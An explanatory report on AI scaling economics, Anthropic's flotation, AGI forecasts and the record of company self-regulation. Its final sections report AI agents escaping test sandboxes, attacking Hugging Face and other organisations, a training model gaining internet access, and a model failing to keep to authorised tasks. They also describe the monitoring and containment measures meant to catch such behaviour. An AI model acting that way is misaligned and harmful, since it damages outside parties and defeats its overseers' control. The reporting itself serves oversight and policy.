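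Expanding the electricity supply is slow for similar reasons. Grid operators often need many years to plan and build new transmission lines. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but that doesn't speed up construction.

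Companies can answer customers' requests from many sites, wherever power is available. A single training run is harder to split because its chips must constantly exchange results, so spreading it across distant data centres would require very fast links. Power may therefore limit the size of the largest training run well before it limits how much people use AI.

### A thousandfold increase, worked through

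At fivefold growth, the number of years needed for a thousandfold increase is

n = ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 6.91 / 1.61 = 4.3

Starting from Grok 4, that leads to autumn 2029. The table shows what such a run would need. The starting cost of $500 million and power of 150 megawatts are round numbers for illustration.

| Input | Starting run | Run 1,000 times larger | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | Fivefold growth a year |
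| Cost | $500 million | $108 billion | Cost grows 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend |
| Power | 150 megawatts | 35 gigawatts | Chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year; the run takes equally long |
| Text | 41 trillion tokens | 1,300 trillion tokens | Chinchilla recipe, with all compute spent on pre-training |

The cost estimate assumes that compute will get much cheaper. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost only 3.5-fold, each unit of compute must get about 30% cheaper every year, as it did in the past. If chip prices stopped falling, the run would cost $500 billion.

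Thirty-five gigawatts is the output of about 35 large nuclear reactors and seven times the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI took as its baseline for all AI data centres in the United States. A training run three times as long would need about 12 gigawatts, as much as a dozen of today's largest sites combined. Training would also need more than three times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues think the web can supply.

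The thousandfold run is also two and a half times the size of the largest one Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. So someone who believes the scale-alone claim can reasonably expect a few hundred times Grok 4's compute by the end of the decade, but a factor of 1,000 or more would probably take several years longer.

### How sales pay for the next model

Companies pay for this growth with money from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally after first-quarter results. Specialised AI developers mostly rent computing capacity from these and other firms.

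Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not equally reliable. A company publishes a prospectus before selling shares to the public. US rules require an outside audit of the annual accounts in it, but not of later interim figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has vouched for the prospectus's accuracy. OpenAI has postponed its initial public offering to 2027, so it has no comparable document.

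| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim figures in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Interim figures in the amended prospectus |
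| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion, annualised | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Near $70 billion, annualised | Unnamed sources, reported by Axios |

An annualised figure multiplies a recent period's sales to cover a year, so for a growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past year. Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to $68 billion on that basis. If Axios's sources are right, the two companies are about the same size.

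Anthropic's accounts show how a commercial product finances research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue went to running Claude for paying customers and 19 cents to partner fees and marketing. At least 36 cents went to computing power for training, research and Claude's use inside the company. Customers who pay to have Claude write software are therefore also funding its successor. A better successor brings in more revenue, which pays for a larger training run.

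Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on the high price of $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third.

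### Anthropic's flotation

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first specialised frontier developer to go public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares ended the day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The main US share indexes fell by more than 2% the same day.

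Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic's prospectus reports for six months involved no cash leaving the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from loans that investors can swap for shares. These loans rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

Its spending commitments are more serious. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and expects to incur $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030. That averages $105 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's list of the main contracts, Anthropic can't cancel most of them unless the supplier fails to deliver. The main exception is a deal for up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI, which either side can end with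 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together with the proceeds of the flotation, that would cover a little over two years of those payments even with no revenue. The company is in no immediate danger, but it can't meet its commitments to 2030 without much larger sales.

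### Is it a bubble?

Sceptics think investors have paid for demand that may never come. In the weeks before Anthropic's flotation, doubts about debt-funded spending set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. Some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

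They argue in part that much of the money circulates among the same companies. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude. When a supplier invests in its customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, the supplier's sales can rise without new outside demand.

Much of the risk also falls on firms that few customers have heard of. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies borrow to build the data centres, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay, so if Anthropic could not pay, the losses would spread well beyond its own shareholders. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter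 capefearadvisors, found that one firm that leases Google's chips to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

The best reply is that outside customers are spending far more. Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. By his figures, the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He also thought Anthropic's growth might slow once it had caught up with OpenAI, and its quarterly growth did fall, from 144% to 47%. But 47% a quarter is still about 4.6-fold a year, almost exactly the industry's pace in 2025. Anthropic also says that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had, which would be odd if there were no real demand.

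The reply is strong against the claim that few people want the product, but weaker against the claim that investors have overpaid, because that depends on future growth. If Anthropic keeps spending 58% of its revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it will need annual revenue of about $181 billion, or 2.7 times the present rate, to afford $105 billion of compute a year. Reaching that revenue would take under eight months at 47% growth a quarter, but more than two and a half years at 10%, and the company would still have to pay its compute bills in the meantime.

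There are some reasons to expect slower growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and that five customers provide a quarter of its revenue. McKinsey's figures for AI's effect on operating profit are also flat, so it is unclear how long customers will keep raising their budgets.

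### If the money stopped

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth as feasible, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. A crash would slow growth but would not undo what companies have already built. Most data centres would keep running, possibly under new owners, and cheaper chips might even help surviving developers.

If compute for the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with capacity, a thousandfold increase would take 7.2 years instead of 4.3. If compute only doubled every year, it would take ten. Slower growth would hurt the scale-alone claim most, though it would delay the claim's test without refuting it. A run that nobody could afford would not be evidence that scaling had failed, though sceptics would be tempted to treat it that way.

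Better algorithms would partly offset a slump. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need about 2.5 times less compute each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in 7.5 years even if hardware were frozen. The estimate has a wide range, however, and progress would probably slow, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. The extended-methods claim could therefore still hold through a long slump, though progress would be slower. The self-improvement claim would depend largely on whether companies protected their research budgets. Anthropic already uses more computing power for research, training and internal use than for serving customers, so it could shrink its next big training run and still leave plenty for its automated researchers.

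## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect and how they have fared

How long investors must keep paying depends on how far away AGI is, and experts disagree about that by decades. Toby Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. Forecasts are convenient for officials because they turn the evidence described so far into a date or a probability, but a date means little unless officials know who gave it, when, and what event the forecaster had in mind.

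### What researchers said in surveys

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

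The 76% result is closest to a rejection of the scale-alone claim. TechSpot, a technology news site, described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The word "approaches" is somewhat broader, and a respondent could have taken it to include ordinary research on the same methods. But someone who expected AGI from today's methods plus several years of such research could also have answered "unlikely", so we can infer little from the 76% about the extended-methods claim, and even less about whether AI could find the missing pieces itself.

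The 76% figure may also represent fewer people than it seems to, because AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If about 31% also chose AGI, the 76% would be about 110 people. Many respondents also seem to have shared Marcus's preference for hybrid systems. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning needs.

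When the survey was taken, the first reasoning models were only months old, and the respondents had seen none of the 2026 test results. Some would presumably answer differently today, though the results since then don't show that scale alone was enough.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. Both estimates were conditional on science continuing without disruption.

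The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the 50% date for all occupations was 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and both questions were about what will be possible rather than what firms will adopt. If machines can do every task by 2047, it isn't obvious why occupations would take another 69 years. The researchers may have thought of separate, well-defined pieces of work when they read "task", and of trust, responsibility and dealing with people when they read "occupation".

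The forecasts also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another survey in 2024. Researchers answered it that December, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, 21 months later.

### Panels and prediction platforms

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding threshold: AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens,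 the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

News reports can easily leave out the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after that date.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. For the first "general" AI, it was October 2032, from about 1,900. Metaculus has to settle these questions with fixed tests, which include learning an old Atari game for the weaker version and assembling a model car with a robot for the stronger one. A system could pass all the tests without being a good lawyer, and one that could do every office job might still fail the stronger version because it couldn't do the physical assembly.

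### Forecasts by named people

The best-known scenario of imminent AGI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past.

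The group has since moved its dates substantially, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. By spring 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts only slightly.

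METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's minds. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could replace them with the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed.

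Lifland and colleagues describe METR's report as their biggest single source, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. A forecast that moves by three years after one report could move back after another. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat a serious possibility as the expected outcome.

Paul Christiano's warning, also from November, drew attention partly because of his position. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, advises the US government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) speaks only for himself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence that could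 overthrow a government. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano himself refers less exactly to "a reasonable chance" of systems much better than people at almost everything.

He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than there were in the previous decade, and that the same could happen in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and needs more computing power for experiments, which is also the main uncertainty about a self-sustaining loop.

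Naam draws the opposite conclusion from work inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasters have extended those results to much messier jobs. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both findings could be right about different companies and kinds of work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

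Other sceptical statements are harder to score. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI would take about another decade. By December he was calling the new coding agents a "powerful alien tool", according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, but praising a tool does not amount to revising his AGI forecast. Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He was judging one scenario, so he could still be right if AGI arrived by another route.

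### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of technical progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting in six months what took between six and 18. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

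Forecasters' underestimates of AI test scores don't justify moving every AGI forecast earlier, because people have also overestimated AI's practical effects, as in the biology trial and METR's 2025 programming trial. Most definitions of AGI concern practical work, so a good record of forecasting test scores is only partial evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

AI 2027 is unusually easy to check because it contained so many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own forecast and could have been lenient, but they rejected an alternative method that would have given them a better grade.

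They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Neither range accounts for slower growth in computing power or for more help from AI.

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless say that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the models' capabilities and the second concerns how much they speed up research. If the second is right, the models' scores should begin to catch up with the scenario during 2027. If the scores keep improving at only three quarters of the scenario's pace, either METR's estimate was too high or the acceleration at Anthropic was not typical of the industry.

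Amodei's predictions fit Todd's rule fairly well. In March 2025 he said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic, which is not a typical employer, said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. At Davos in January 2026 he said the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If such predictions take up to three times as long as stated, this one could come true at any time up to January 2029. Evidence from software companies suggests it has not come true yet.

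Older predictions missed by much more. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Simon had no system that could do more than a small fraction of human work, so his error is weak evidence about forecasts based on today's models. Hinton's error is more relevant to those forecasts. AI did become good at reading scans, but he treated that one task as the radiologist's whole job.

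### Why the dates differ so much

| Forecast | Made in | What has to exist | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
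| Metaculus, "general" | July 2026 | A system that passes fixed tests, one of them robotic | Median October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, in Patel's summary | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | One in three within a year |

Definitions account for some of the spread, but the last two rows describe more powerful systems than the Metaculus tests require and still have earlier dates. Christiano and the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to take over AI research, after which they think the remaining abilities would follow quickly. People who doubt this step expect occupations to be automated at different speeds. The forecasters are therefore divided more by whether they expect AI to improve itself than by how they define AGI.

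The dates of the answers also matter, because everyone in the first four rows answered before METR published its findings in November. METR's report influenced the answers in both of the last two rows, so they do not independently confirm each other. Cotra's extrapolation from the same report also points to superintelligence within a year, but it adds little new evidence.

The results also depend on who answers. People who join a forecasting site or write scenarios about AGI have usually thought more about it than the average researcher, and they are also more likely to believe that it is near. AAAI's respondents have their own reasons for caution. According to its report, the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Universities also cannot afford to train the leading models, so an academic's skills would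 lose value if scale were all that mattered.

Company leaders profit from predicting early dates, and independent forecasters gain attention from doing so. Christiano's incentives are mixed. His main employer, a research centre that works on controlling advanced AI, benefits if people take the danger seriously, but his call to slow down goes against OpenAI's commercial interest. Such incentives are a reason to prefer forecasters who publish their numbers early and report their own errors, as Todd and AI Futures have done.

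### What a regulator can do with the numbers

The table's rows describe different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. The median is also often the wrong figure for an official to use. If a new rule takes two years to come into force, the official needs to know the chance that AGI arrives within those two years, which even people with late medians may consider substantial. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. AI Impacts' respondents, whose median for all tasks was 2047, gave a 10% chance by 2027.

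In the same 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good results from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance.

A year without superintelligence would not settle who was right. Suppose an official gives equal weight to Christiano's one in three and a sceptic's 2%. Christiano's forecast implies a 67% chance that the year passes without superintelligence, and the sceptic's implies 98%. If none arrives, the official should raise the sceptic's weight only from 50% to about 60% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.67)). If companies slow down during the year, even that increase is too large, because Christiano's forecast assumes that they don't.

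Officials can learn more from forecasts of nearer events. They could ask believers and sceptics what share of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects an AI agent will complete by the end of 2027, or whether OpenAI's models will succeed at week-long research tasks four times out of five. The two groups' answers should differ widely, and the results would come in while there was still time to change a rule.

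## The record of company self-regulation

In the United States, AI companies have written many of the rules for developing their most powerful models. Their behavior in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence on whether governments can leave that work to them. This evidence consists of case reports, with no closely regulated AI company for comparison, but some of the cases are well documented.

### How a safety framework works

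A safety framework names the capabilities a company considers dangerous. It also sets out how the company will test for them, which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and who decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed these steps:

1. Threshold. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to be Critical is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.
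2. Test. In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more tests, the company announced on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that it had.
3. Safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate protection before the release of a High model. A Critical model needs it during development too.
4. Decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

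OpenAI controls every step of its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the April 2025 version, the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework two weeks before Astra's release. The new rules may be better because the company has a real model to work from, but writing them so late also means it knows how they would affect the release.

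Anthropic's framework has similar thresholds, for example for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For future models, it now requires a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, instead of fixed lists of safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether the argument is good enough. If the argument relies heavily on how risky other companies' models are, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it.

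### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) removed this unconditional pledge in version 3.0, published on 24 February.

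Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to drop the pledge. The company argues that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before competition had tested it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

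The July 2026 version contains two conditional pledges to delay, both for models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

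Neither pledge covers the most likely case, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, so the first pledge hardly applies now, and one careless rival is enough to cancel the second. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that.

OpenAI has its own exception. According to Fortune (2025), it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reports a further condition, that the overall level of risk must not rise. Each company's restraint therefore depends partly on what it believes about the others, and a company could relax that restraint because of a mistaken belief alone.

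Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as the Trust's new power to request outside reviews. Others reduced it. Since July, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Frequent revision makes sense in a new field, and Anthropic has been open about its lapses. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic didn't need an outside regulator's approval for this change, though a regulator might have given it.

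### The breaches of 2026

Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, took part. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found out only four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its leading models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the July attack through the new system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Adequate monitoring would probably have given OpenAI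 time to stop the attack.

One reason a company might put off such monitoring is that it uses computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20%. If the same work takes a fifth more computing power, a company with a fixed supply of chips gets a sixth less done.

The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI's engineers knew about the attack when they built the system. A harder test came on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Press Trust of India reported the incident in September, citing OpenAI, and OpenAI gave more details in a policy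 document on 18 November. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Detection had improved since July, but containment failed again a month after OpenAI announced its new precautions.

Both models were still in development, so rules that apply only from release would have missed both incidents.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from their test environments that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. Anthropic says it then halted external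 cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. California, which is suing OpenAI, counts 80 at that company alone.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their findings. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

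### Pauses, a withheld model and restricted access

In August OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the training it does to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the 28th. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra's early results in hacking tests as the reasons. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to authorised tasks in internal tests. A safety framework is meant to make a company give up a launch because of its own test results, as OpenAI did here.

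The pauses were short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelved model, so we can't infer that a company would hold back for a year while a rival overtook it. But the pauses weaken the argument that one company's pause is always self-defeating, because OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice and was still among the leaders in November.

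OpenAI also restricts who can use its most dangerous tools. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber only to a few customers it had screened. The model specialises in finding security holes and working out how to attack them. OpenAI says it helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. To help defenders, the company has reported 304 critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, with proposed repairs. It plans to widen access within weeks, and the restriction's effectiveness will then depend on how well it vets a larger group.

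### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers can find faults that a company has missed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the US government's AI testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year. Combined with another kind of attack, the flaws could have let an intruder control the systems the agent was using. The combined attack worked about half the time.

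In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further and embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. By December both companies had brought in evaluators, on rather different terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
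| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may redact a few categories, such as customer data | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind conclusions |

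CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* report the terms of METR's access. The terms are generous as written, but Anthropic still removed from the November assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, and evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

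OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but on a smaller scale than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. He describes a further restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This protection is useful because a string of refusals would itself be informative. Apollo's four months run into 2027, so in December OpenAI had delivered signed agreements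 and access, but not yet the main reports.

Both teams are tiny for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners. He says large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure behind them, while six people will be busy just keeping up with a frontier developer's documents.

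### Goodwill and dissent

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it can't do them without the access and free use of models that AI companies give it. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

METR's list of past model evaluations marks only three as having no company involvement, and all three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) decided which of their non-public information could appear in it. METR still criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and later found that the August one understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But a company can influence an evaluator without censoring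 it, because it can invite a different one next time.

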